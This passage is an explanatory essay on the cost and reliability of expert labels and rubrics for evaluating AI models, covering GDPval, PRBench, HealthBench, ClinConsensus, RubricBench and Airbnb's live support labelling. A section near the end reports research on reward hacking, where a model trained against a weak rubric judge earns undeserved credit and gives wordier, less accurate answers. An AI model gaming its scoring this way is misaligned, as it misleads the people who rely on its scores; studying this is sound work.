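That saves 11% of the professional's time. With GPT-4o, which won far less often, the professional would have lost time by trying the model. If the win rate rose to 85% and nothing else changed, the total would fall to about 174 minutes, including 109 minutes of review. As models improve, review therefore takes up a larger share of the professional's remaining work, unless it gets faster too.

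The estimate leaves out the cost of a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses. It also treats the win rate as the chance that the work is usable, which is too strict because many of GPT-5's losing deliverables were acceptable.

### What an expert's hour sold for in 2026

Most public pay rates come from advertisements. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) repeats rates that Bloomberg collected from recruiters, and InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) describes one listing on Mercor. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives the median rate that each hiring platform advertises, so its ranges run from the lowest platform median to the highest.

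| Profession | Dollars per hour | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologist | up to 500 | Estimate in a research paper, 2026 | Unell and colleagues |
| Civil rights attorney | up to 400 | Advertised, October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physicist | 170 | Advertised, October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Software engineer | up to 120 | Advertised, October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Financial adviser | 90–150 | One listing, July 2026 | InvestmentNews |
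| Medicine and nursing | 37–180 | Platform medians, 7 November to 4 December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
| Law | 20–141 | Platform medians, same period | AITraining.jobs |
| Finance and accounting | 18–180 | Platform medians, same period | AITraining.jobs |
| Software and IT | 30–110 | Platform medians, same period | AITraining.jobs |

Pay depends as much on the platform as on the profession. Law roles pay a median of $141 an hour on one platform and $20 on another. This is partly because platforms recruit in different countries, but a large gap remains among jobs open to US residents. For those jobs, in the group that covers law, medicine and finance, the training-data company Surge AI advertises a median of $300 an hour and Volga Partners advertises $24. The roles probably also differ in seniority and difficulty. A developer who finds legal labels at $20 an hour therefore has reason to check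 where the lawyers are and how experienced they are.

An advertised rate also doesn't show how many hours of work are available. Mercor's reported payroll averages about $133 a day per contractor, which is less than the top hourly rate in its range for financial advisers, so most contractors must be working short hours or earning much lower rates. A developer that hires through a platform presumably pays the platform's margin on top of the expert's pay.

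### A legal expert for $1.50

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) paid far less for expert verdicts in *LEXRUBRIC*. LexRubric is a set of 649 questions about Chinese law, each with a list of criteria that an answer either meets or doesn't. To check a model judge, three legal experts scored six models' answers to 50 of the questions. This cost about $1.50 per question per expert, or $221 in all. If each expert scored all six answers, the price was about 25 cents per answer, while one GDPval comparison cost $86.

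Pay explains only part of the difference. LexRubric's experts were legal practitioners or doctoral students who had passed China's national legal examination, while GDPval's cost estimate uses US wages for a mix of occupations. But $86 is about 350 times 25 cents, so even if the hourly rates differed sevenfold, as the platform medians for law do, a factor of about 50 would remain.

The rest has to come from how long the work takes. A GDPval grader may have to open two spreadsheets, trace the figures in each to the reference files, and decide which one a client would prefer. A LexRubric expert reads a written answer and marks, for instance, whether it puts a repairer's claim on a car ahead of the lender's. But at an assumed $20 an hour, $1.50 buys four and a half minutes, very little time for six answers and an average of 19 criteria. The experts either earned less than $20 an hour or read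 very fast, and fast reading would make their labels less reliable.

LexRubric's experts could work quickly because others had already done the slow work of writing reference answers and criteria. Three experts did this for each of 872 questions, at $44 to $74 per expert per question, or about $154,000 in total. Only 649 questions passed the quality checks, so each usable question cost about $237 to prepare. That is a little less than the lowest estimate for testing two models on GDPval. Once the criteria were written, three experts could score another model on all 649 questions for about $480, or a model judge could apply the criteria for even less.

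So written criteria are cheaper for testing many models on the same questions. Comparing finished work makes more sense for testing a few models, or when it is hard to list in advance what makes the work good. For example, a GDPval grader can reward a stage plot for being easy to read in a dark hall, even if nobody thought to make that a criterion.

### Work that fits in a prompt

The professionals could compare finished work only because GDPval leaves out much of what people do in their jobs. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded manual work, tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge or communication with other people, and tasks that require proprietary software or personal data, so the teaching consultants' conversations with faculty wouldn't have qualified. The public subset covers only 208 of the 1,470 tasks that the US government's occupational database lists for the included occupations,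 about 14%.

The requests also spell out nearly everything. Graders considered 89% of the public tasks well specified, but at work people often have to find out what the task is. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of giving less context by cutting the requests to 42% of their length on average, removing details such as where to find a figure in the files or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the missing context. A high win rate on the full requests is therefore weaker evidence of how well a model would do in a job where the manager gives only brief instructions.

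Each task also has a deliverable from only one professional. A model that beats it has done better than that person did on that occasion, and the person may have been working below their usual standard.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that selecting occupations by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, is a mistake, because AI's impact is concentrated in a few fields and the best models are too expensive for many ordinary tasks. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, cybersecurity and law, and leaves out government and real estate. That selection is sensible for tracking the most advanced models but poor for estimating how much of the economy's office work AI can do, which is closer to GDPval's purpose.

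### Later scores, and a re-run without experts

Scores rose quickly after the first round. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported wins or ties in 84.9% of comparisons for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 82.3% for GPT-5.5 Pro and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Differences of 2 or 3 points are hard to distinguish from noise in a test with 220 tasks, so GDPval had become less useful for ranking the best models. Patwardhan and colleagues had expected this and suggested replacing the professional's deliverable with a stronger model's. EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September.

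The testing company Artificial Analysis replaced the human graders with AI models in its version, GDPval-AA. Models work on the 220 public tasks as agents, with a command line and web access, and the judges compare their work with other models' work rather than the professional's. Gemini 3 Pro was originally the only judge, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The current version draws one of three judges for each comparison, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

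The results become Elo ratings, as used in chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side will win. Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866, against a reference model fixed at 1600. On the usual Elo scale, that 266-point gap means winning about 82% of the time. The next two models, from Meta and the Chinese company Kimi, are rated 1857 and 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points either way, so the order of the three is uncertain.

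Removing the experts makes it affordable to test every new model, and using judges from three companies should limit the favouritism that OpenAI's grader seemed to show. But the ratings are now based on which work other models choose. Checking whether professionals would make the same choices would take another round of expert comparisons on recent models, whose deliverables are probably harder to tell apart than those from 2025.

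Artificial Analysis no longer counts GDPval-AA in its main index. The office-work test with the most weight in the index is now AA-Briefcase. Industry experts built its projects, which last several weeks and include thousands of source files. Agents have to search for much of the information that a GDPval request would have pointed them to, though they still can't ask anyone a question.

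## Lawyers, finance professionals and doctors writing scoring rubrics

Like LexRubric's criteria, the rubrics that lawyers, finance professionals and doctors write for other tests are expensive to write but cheap to reuse, because a model judge can apply them to every later answer.

The saving can be large. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) used 19,356 criteria to test 20 models on law and finance questions, three times each, which required about 1.2 million verdicts. At an assumed one minute per verdict, human graders would have needed more than 19,000 hours, and each further model would take nearly 1,000 more.

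### One answer and its score

One PRBench question comes from a lawyer in New Hampshire. A police officer searched a client's house without a warrant, and the client recorded the officer on his phone. The officer arrested the client, who now faces a felony wiretapping charge because the video has sound. The lawyer asks how best to fight the charge before trial. The table applies five of the criteria to an invented answer.

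| Criterion | Weight | Does the answer do this? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a federal appeals court decision on recording the police | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Argues for dismissal if the indictment doesn't allege a knowing mental state | +9 | No | 0 |
| Notes that New Hampshire's wiretapping law differs from Massachusetts's | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Suggests taking the arguments to the prosecutor before filing a motion | +3 | Yes | 3 |
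| Mentions *State v. Gerring* | −5 | Yes | −5 |

The −5 is an assumption. The rubric classes a mention of *Gerring* as "detrimental", which on PRBench's scale means a weight between −7 and −4. The score divides the points earned by the highest possible total:

score = (10 + 5 + 3 − 5) / (10 + 9 + 5 + 3) = 13 / 27 = 0.48

Without the unwanted citation, the answer would score 18/27, or 0.67. An answer that earns few points and triggers penalties can score below zero and lower the model's average.

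The wording of a criterion also affects the score. If the last line gave five points for *not* mentioning *Gerring*, the same answer would earn 18 points out of 32, or 0.56. Akyürek and colleagues therefore rescale the scores when they compare categories of criteria with different amounts of penalty.

### Who wrote PRBench's criteria

Akyürek and colleagues at the training-data company Scale AI recruited 182 lawyers and finance professionals to write 1,100 questions that they, their colleagues or their clients would care about, with 10 to 30 grading criteria each. The lawyers had law degrees, and the finance professionals needed a master's degree, the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. For each criterion, the writer chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a weight within that level's range.

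A second expert reviewed and edited each task. Software checked the criteria against a set of design rules, and the team read a random sample by hand. Finally, experts who had not written the task marked each criterion as justified or not, and accepted 93.9% of them. At that rate, experts would reject about 1,200 of the 19,356 criteria. This check is also weaker than it sounds, because a reviewer can approve every criterion listed without noticing that others are missing.

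Some criteria break the design rule that each criterion should test a single thing. In a question about keeping a bank's liquid assets above the legal minimum, one ten-point criterion requires the answer to state all four steps in a series. An answer with three of them should earn nothing, but a lenient judge might give it all ten points.

### Whether a judge reads the criteria as an expert would

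To choose a judge, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three models grade GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 tasks. The graders marked whether each criterion held.

| Grader | Average kappa with the experts | Average macro-F1 with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |

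Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising the criteria an answer meets and those it fails. Two of the models score slightly higher than the second expert on kappa and slightly lower on macro-F1, but these differences are too small to support any conclusion. The team chose o4-mini because it was cheaper to run.

A judge can agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still be wrong quite often. Suppose two experts grade 100 criteria and agree on 80. On the other 20, the judge always sides with one of them, so it agrees with each expert on 10 of those on average. To reach 80 agreements per expert, it needs to match them on only 70 of the 80 criteria they agreed on, so it could contradict both experts on the remaining 10.

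Those ten verdicts matter more if they are skewed in the same direction. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a test of the values that agents act on, three psychologists and a model judge scored 100 runs, and the judge gave the same score as the psychologists on 91.8% of 1,080 rubric items. Where they differed, the judge most often gave full marks for something the psychologists considered half done. That kind of error raises every model's score and doesn't average out. It would help if developers reported how often a judge overrules experts who agree, and in which direction.

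Agreement among model judges is even weaker evidence. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer rubrics made the judges agree more with one another but no more with people. *MoveBench* (2026), which covers sports and health coaching, cautions that a rubric verdict is not necessarily correct because several judges agree on it or because one judge repeats it.

A model judge's results on old answers may also overstate how well it grades new ones. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that two model judges agreed with a kappa of 0.654 on the weakest of three research systems, but only 0.398 on the strongest. PRBench's judge passed its test on answers from 2025, and current models' mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

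### HealthBench and its successors

PRBench took its scoring method from HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. Doctors wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, and GPT-4.1 applies them. OpenAI found that the model agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 doctors, who disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The two Volvo engineers had disagreed because one was stricter, but strictness mattered little among the doctors, since which doctor did the grading explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts.

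Doctors disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context that someone could have supplied, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Filling in the missing facts therefore looks like a cheap improvement, but a limited one, since these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No doctor graded the same case twice, so much of the rest could come from individual doctors grading inconsistently.

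OpenAI's follow-up, *HealthBench Professional*, uses real tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT and has three or more doctors write and adjudicate each rubric. That should catch more opinions held by only one doctor, but it means paying more doctors for each rubric.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead reused criteria in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*. They wrote templates for six phases of care for one kind of throat cancer, then filled them in from the records of 405 patients to make 17,688 specific criteria. This spreads the cost of clinical judgment over many patients, but a mistake in a template would be repeated in the criteria made from it.

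### Sending disputed verdicts back to the doctor

Model judges can also help find mistakes in expert labels. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) tried this in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models on Expert-Authored Clinical Reasoning*, using five difficult scenarios, including a cardiac arrest during brain surgery. For each scenario, a clinician wrote an ideal answer, which supplied the criteria, and a second clinician checked the rubric for gaps and badly chosen weights. The five rubrics had 184 criteria in total.

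An expert clinician then graded answers from three models, and three model graders did the same. When at least two of the model graders disagreed with the expert on a criterion, the expert reviewed it again and made the final decision. The model graders matched the experts' labels on 92.8% to 94.6% of 552 verdicts.

This is a sensible way to use a doctor's limited time, but the procedure produces some of that agreement. Each time a doctor reconsiders and sides with the graders, the count of disagreements falls by one. Seeing the graders' answer may also pull the doctor towards it, an effect called anchoring. When the graders make the same mistake as the doctor, nobody checks the answer again. A fairer test would use a second doctor who hadn't seen any of the verdicts. Ismail and colleagues don't propose replacing the doctor, and they describe the graders as a "calibration mirror".

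### Two groups of doctors, one set of criteria

In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison between doctors. Their test has 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 criteria each. A group of 90 mostly junior doctors and a separate group of 45 more senior ones graded the same answers from 11 models, which gave 82,500 pairs of verdicts.

Agreement between the groups, measured by macro-F1, ranged from 0.706 for answers by Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 for answers by DeepSeek V3.2. The doctors tended to disagree about answers that left things implicit. In one case, a patient with diabetes had chest tightness, near-fainting and high blood pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 gave plausible general advice, but many criteria required specifics, such as exactly when to seek emergency help. Doctors differed over whether general advice was enough. Macro-F1 was 0.253 for that answer, compared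 with 0.921 for Grok 4.1 Fast's answer to the same case.

An agreement figure can be misleading, as it was for the model judge in this study. GPT-5.1 agreed with the doctors nearly as well as the two groups of doctors agreed with each other, with a macro-F1 of 0.779 with one group and 0.738 with the other, compared with an average of 0.772 between the groups. But it counted only 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the doctors counted 51.0% and 54.3%, so its scores alone would make the models look considerably worse than the doctors judged them to be.

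The rankings of models were more reliable. Zheng and colleagues also trained a small model on doctors' verdicts, which raised its macro-F1 to 0.844 and 0.808. When they ranked models by the number of criteria each judge counted as met, four of GPT-5.1's top five were also in the trained judge's top five. A strict judge may therefore be adequate for choosing between models, but not for deciding whether a model is good enough to use.

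What counts as good enough is itself hard to settle with a rubric. Zheng and colleagues had doctors write their own answers to 285 cases and other doctors grade them. The answers met 34% of the criteria on average, or about 10 out of 30. The team made this the threshold for its main score:

score = max(0, criteria met − 9) / 21

An answer that meets nine criteria scores zero, and one that meets 15 scores 6/21, or 29%. GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of the criteria on average, compared with 34% for the doctors. This doesn't show that it was the better doctor, because a doctor writing to a patient may leave out things that are true and relevant but not worth saying, and a checklist gives no credit for leaving them out. HealthBench had a similar result, with doctors' unaided answers scoring lowest in early tests, according to The Decoder.

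The rubrics took a lot of work. Writing each case took 8 to 16 hours, depending on difficulty, and an independent review took another 2 to 4. For 2,500 cases, that comes to 35,000 to 40,000 hours. Zheng and colleagues put the total cost at around 1.6 million yuan, which works out at 40 to 46 yuan (roughly $6) an hour. Either the hours are overestimated or the doctors were paid a small fraction of the American rates for medical labelling.

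### Whether models can write the rubrics

If a model could both write and apply the criteria, most of this cost would disappear. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 1,147 pairs of answers to general requests, such as coding, science and everyday questions. A model judge had to pick the answer that people preferred, using either no rubric, a rubric it had written itself, or one that people had written from the request alone.

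| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

Guessing would score 50%. The scores are this low partly because the researchers selected pairs that would fool a careless judge, for example where the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Even so, the seven judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with a human rubric than with their own. Generating more criteria or revising them didn't close the gap.

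One request read "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", with no interest rate given. The human rubric required answers to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so it favoured an answer that used an invented rate of 3% over one that asked for the real rate.

Across five methods of generating rubrics, the models recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. The method that recovered the most started from broad criteria that people had chosen, which suggests a short list from an expert could help a lot. More than half of the models' criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations, which seems harsh, because some may be valid points the human writers missed.

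The judges also made mistakes with good rubrics. One noted that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, then chose it anyway for its better explanation. RubricBench doesn't cover law or medicine, and newer models may do better. For now, its results support letting a model draft criteria, but not letting the model decide alone what matters.

### What the author didn't foresee

A GDPval grader can consider a strength or fault that nobody listed in advance, but a judge with a checklist may have no item to score it under.

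Rubrics give much less weight to what an answer should avoid than to what it should contain. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, sorted 12,956 criteria by what they checked for. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. A model had written these rubrics, but even in HealthBench the split was 76.1% to 22.5%. Rubric writers can easily list the facts an answer should mention, but listing every way it could mislead is close to impossible.

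Ismail and colleagues reasonably reply that people overlook things too. In one of their scenarios, a patient's BNP, a blood marker of heart strain, had fallen from 1,240 to 680. This was evidence against the obvious diagnosis of continuing fluid overload, but all three models missed it. Their answers were fluent and well organised, so someone comparing them side by side might have missed it too. With a separate criterion for the fall in BNP, the grader has to check whether each answer accounts for it.

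The objection is a reason to supplement rubrics rather than abandon them. Rubric writers can use a trial batch to allow for criteria drift. They can also read a few whole answers without the rubric and note anything important that the rubric didn't score.

### One person's weights

PRBench and the study by Ismail and colleagues don't show how well experts agree on weights, because neither reports two experts weighting the same criteria independently. PRBench's second expert edited the first expert's work, and the second clinician in the other study checked the weights.

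The choice may matter less than it seems. Ismail and colleagues published their results by weight, so it is possible to recalculate the scores with every criterion counting equally:

| Model | Share of weighted points | Share of criteria, unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.7% | 45.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 34.1% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.4% | 33.2% |

Dropping the weights raises each score by about two points and doesn't change the ranking. One reason is that the doctors gave the top weight to 108 of the 184 criteria, so most of them already counted equally. The weights would matter far more in a rubric where two criteria carry half the points.

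ClinConsensus avoids the problem by counting all criteria equally, but Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores how serious an error is. Weights also help show where models fail. In the clinical scenarios, the models met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. The size of that gap is not very reliable, because there were just ten trivial criteria and the researchers had kept only scenarios that the models found hard.

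### Training a model to satisfy the rubric

The most worrying objection is that when developers use a rubric for training as well as testing, the model will learn to earn undeserved points if the judge gives them too easily. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many answers, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions and comparing the training judge's verdicts with those of three stronger models. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the judge's scores kept rising, but the stronger models' scores rose much less. Early in the medical training, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the criteria for which the judge had newly given credit. By the end, they rejected 65%. The judge's most common mistake was to give credit for a criterion with several requirements when the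 answer met only some of them. A judge could make the same mistake with PRBench's four-step liquidity criterion.

A stronger training judge kept the figure between 15% and 21%, but didn't solve the problem. The three strong models picked the trained model's answer on 85.8% of medical questions when they compared answers using the rubric, but picked the original model's on 78.4% when they compared them without it. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

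This is strong evidence that a rubric score and overall quality can move in opposite directions. It is weaker evidence about rubrics written by experts, because a model wrote the training criteria, though the same pattern appeared on HealthBench. Models also judged the comparisons that didn't use the rubric, so doctors might have preferred the longer answers.

Researchers are working on fixes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model never trains on the same list twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs weak criteria before training starts. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria that penalise specific faults.

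The problem is milder when a rubric is used only as a test. In ClinConsensus, where the models had not been trained on the criteria, answer length barely correlated with score (0.056), though the correlation rose to 0.212 after adjusting for differences between models and cases. Developers therefore have good reason to keep their test rubrics out of training. Akyürek and colleagues published PRBench's 1,100 tasks and their criteria, but kept a further set private to check whether later models were trained on the public ones.

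## Airbnb: labelling during live customer support

Doctors and lawyers who write rubrics have to set their usual work aside, but in 2025 Airbnb tried collecting labels from support workers while they were answering customers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the pilot in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, where "agent" means the support worker.

The AI system in the pilot drafts replies for support workers, who decide what the customer receives. When a customer writes, the system searches about ten thousand documents, including help pages, internal policies and past cases. A language model then writes replies based on the search results.

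### Four labels from one message

The worker sees two suggested replies in random order, possibly from different models, and marks one as slightly better, better or significantly better. They then record whether they used a suggestion, explain why in their own words, and rate the relevance of the documents used for the suggestions. Finally, they add any information they needed that the system hadn't found, such as a policy or a practice nobody had written down.

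In one example, a guest complains of being charged for a reservation that the host hasn't accepted yet. The worker explains that hosts have 24 hours to respond and that Airbnb releases the payment if they decline. To label the reply, the worker selects the reservation's "pending" status and the internal guidance on the 24-hour limit from a list. The list also includes a past case about a failed payment, which looks similar but doesn't help.

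The missing-knowledge label can reveal that the search always overlooks a certain policy, which the relevance ratings can't do because workers rate only documents that the system used.

### What the labels cost

Workers have already read the conversation, looked up the reservation and found the right policy by the time they start labelling. Anyone who labels the same case later has to repeat that work. Airbnb's earlier process required this repetition because people labelled logged and simulated conversations in spreadsheets and a separate labelling tool.

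The pilot involved 40 support workers who served US customers through a messaging channel where replies were due within hours. Each labelled about 11 cases a day, and together they labelled more than 5,000. At that rate, the group would label 5,000 cases in less than 12 working days.

| Label | Median minutes | Mean minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 1.30 | 4.02 |
| Use of a suggestion, with reasons | 0.95 | 3.71 |
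| Document relevance | 1.87 | 4.65 |
| Missing knowledge | 1.63 | 3.41 |
| Sum | 5.75 | 15.78 |

A labelling budget has to cover the total time, which is the mean time per case multiplied by the number of cases. Zhao and colleagues treat the median as the best guide to effort, because a few very long times pull up the mean. Labelling eleven cases a day takes about an hour according to the medians and nearly three hours according to the means. The true figure is probably in between, since a worker may leave the form open while helping another customer. At an assumed $25 an hour, labelling one case costs between $2.40 and $6.58.

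Zhao et al. write that participants stayed about as productive as coworkers who didn't label, but they publish no figures. Their claim is plausible if labelling took an hour a day, but would be surprising if it took three. They also acknowledge that workers could tire of labelling over a longer period, and suggest rotating the duty.

Making labelling part of the job at least ensured a steady supply of labels. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes improving an internal assistant at the chip company NVIDIA with limited user feedback, even though the assistant served more than 30,000 employees. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless suggest making labels optional in future, with "skip" as the default, and correcting statistically for workers' choice of which cases to label. For example, if workers labelled half of their difficult cases but only a tenth of their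 routine ones, each routine label would count five times as much as each difficult one.

Updating the models took weeks in the pilot, compared with three months under the earlier process. Airbnb also automated the retraining as part of the same project, which may account for some of the time saved.

### Agreement with one's own reply

The labels also scored higher on what Zhao and colleagues call agreement. The last column comes from a later experiment with the same labelling tool.

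| Label | Earlier process | Live pilot | Later experiment, labelled at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 0.635 | 0.832 | 0.675 |
| Use of a suggestion | 0.721 | 0.775 | 0.755 |
| Document relevance | 0.436 | 0.923 | 0.946 |

Agreement here means that a worker's labels are consistent with the reply the worker sent, not that two experts gave the same verdict. Human experts and a model judge looked for contradictions between the labels and the reply, and the score averages their findings. For example, a worker might prefer suggestion A but send B, reject a suggestion for its formatting and then use the same formatting, or tell a customer to cancel while marking the cancellation policy as irrelevant.

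These checks catch careless labels, but they can't show whether a label is correct. A worker who misremembers the refund policy can promise the wrong amount, mark the wrong document as relevant and still be consistent.

The comparison with the earlier process also favours the pilot because its labellers had written the replies themselves, whereas earlier labellers were presumably judging conversations that someone else had handled. People tend to be more consistent with themselves than with a colleague. The jump in document relevance is good evidence that workers know which documents they used, but weaker evidence that those were the right documents.

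The improvement in preference labels is less certain. Agreement was 20 points higher than in the earlier process during the pilot, but only 4 points higher in the later experiment. Zhao and colleagues don't explain the difference.

### Labelling at once or afterwards

That experiment tested whether labelling could work in live chat, where customers won't wait six minutes for someone to fill in a form. Support workers labelled about 2,000 cases, some during the conversation and others after it.

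Delaying the labelling made almost no difference to agreement on preference, use or document relevance. But agreement on missing knowledge was 76.5% when workers labelled immediately and 63.9% when they labelled later. Workers may forget which page they consulted after moving on to another customer.

Most of that gap came from the model judge, whose score for missing knowledge rose from 57.6% to 76.1%. The human reviewers' score rose from 70.3% to 76.8%, a statistically significant increase but only about half the headline gain.

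Zhao and colleagues justify averaging the judge's scores with the human scores by saying that the two correlate above 0.90. That figure matches the correlation between the eight pairs of averages from this experiment. It shows that the judge and the humans broadly agreed on which kinds of label were more consistent, but not that they flagged the same cases.

They recommend recording missing knowledge immediately if the customer can wait, and leaving the other labels until after the reply. This seems sensible even if the gain is only 6.5 points, because recording missing knowledge typically takes less than two minutes.

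### Whether the models improved

Zhao and colleagues trained the system on labels from each process and tested it on the most recent tenth of the pilot's labels.

| Measure | Before training | Earlier process's labels | Live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the first 75 results | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the first 8 results that are relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
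| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap in cited documents | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Citation overlap is the number of documents that both the model and the worker cited, divided by the number that either cited. If each cites four documents and they have one in common, the overlap is 1/7, or 0.14. So even the best model mostly cited different documents from the worker.

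Every measure improved, but labels from the earlier process account for between 41% and 70% of each gain. The rest may come more from filtering than from live labelling. Before training, a model judge removed examples that contradicted the worker's reply or didn't follow the instructions. It discarded 14.3% of the examples for the search models and 34.5% of those for the model that writes replies.

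With the filter, the share of relevant documents found rose from 0.670 to 0.708 and citation overlap rose from 0.112 to 0.131, while the other measures barely changed. Without it, the live labels scored exactly the same as the earlier process's labels on both of these measures and on the relevance of the first eight results. If those figures are right, Airbnb might have gained much of the benefit by filtering its old labels. A filter this strict may also discard cases where the worker was right and the judge was wrong.

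The test set is another reason for caution. The same workers made its labels, with the same tool and habits, as made the live training labels, which gives models trained on those labels an advantage. Labels from experts outside the pilot would have made a fairer test. Testing on the latest cases is still better than testing on a random sample, because the model can't train on cases from the test period.

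Airbnb's later guidance would help here. In *Eval-driven development*, Girme, Miller and colleagues, including the pilot study's first author, recommend that teams start with 20 to 100 cases labelled by subject experts and settle any disagreements among the experts before automating anything. A set that small is cheap enough to create separately from the training labels.

Some of the live labels' 2.2-point lead over the earlier ones on helpfulness could also be noise. Language models scored helpfulness, and Saberidokht reports in *From weeks to a day* that at Airbnb the same judge's scores drift by about 1% between runs on identical data. Real improvements are often only 1% to 3%.

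The strongest evidence of improvement is that people preferred the newly trained model's reply in 60% of comparisons and the original model's in 33%. Workers also used suggestions 4.5% more often, though Zhao and colleagues don't give the underlying rates.

Preferences alone were a poor training signal. Training on clear preferences raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered citation overlap from 0.123 to 0.109. When training was limited to clearly preferred replies that workers had also used, helpfulness was 0.718 and citation overlap was 0.137. Workers may check facts more carefully when they have to send a reply to a customer, which is a good reason to record both which reply they prefer and whether they use it.

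Training on the labels helped weak models most. It raised the helpfulness score of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters from 0.373 to 0.636, but a 70-billion-parameter version improved only from 0.632 to 0.644. These models are now old, and current ones probably have even less to gain. For current models, the labels may be more useful as tests and as a record of which documents the search misses.

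The pilot has no published results for customers, such as their satisfaction or how quickly workers solved their problems. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports such results for the bank Nubank. Compared with earlier versions, Nubank's card-delivery agent scored 37 points higher on customers' willingness to recommend the service, and the share of requests resolved without a person rose by 29 points. Support workers still scored about 10 points higher with customers. Publishing both the recommendation score and the share resolved without a person matters, because a company can easily raise satisfaction by passing every difficult customer to a person.

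### Current practice as the standard

Labels from daily work record what support workers do, which may not be what they should do. Suppose workers often offer a partial refund when the policy allows a full one, because a partial refund needs no approval. They will prefer and send drafts that offer partial refunds, and mark the matching documents as relevant. After training, the system will suggest partial refunds more often. Anchoring will make workers more likely to accept these suggestions, so the next round of labels will seem to confirm that partial refunds are right.

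Current practice can also be better than the written policy, and the missing-knowledge step lets workers record useful habits that aren't documented. To tell good habits from bad ones, Airbnb could ask experienced colleagues to answer a sample of cases without seeing any suggestions, then compare their answers with both the policy and the labels.

Automation makes this harder because no support worker handles the cases that Airbnb's AI resolves alone, so nobody labels them while doing their job. Analysts cited in Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026) put these cases at about 40% of support issues in the latest quarter, up from 33% the quarter before. The cases that still reach workers are probably harder than average, and labels on them are a poor guide to how well the AI does alone. Checking the AI's own cases means paying someone to read them from the beginning,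 a cost the pilot avoided.

In the longer term, there may also be fewer people who can do the checking. VentureBeat's *The enterprise risk nobody is modeling* describes a "hollowing out" in which models still produce expert-looking work while people lose the ability to correct it.

### When a policy changes

A correct label can become wrong when the company changes its rules. Suppose Airbnb has 1,000 labelled cases and a new refund policy changes the right answer in 100 of them. Two AI agents each answer 810 of the other 900 cases correctly. In the 100 affected cases, one always follows the new policy and the other always follows the old one.

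| | Score with updated labels | Score with old labels |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that follows the new policy | 91% | 81% |
| Agent that follows the old policy | 81% | 91% |

The old labels make the worse agent look 10 points better. Training on them would also teach a model the old policy.

Relevance labels go out of date in the same way. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) points out that the same text can be good evidence on one date and outdated on another. A label that marks a refund page as relevant therefore needs a date or a link to the version of the page that the worker read.

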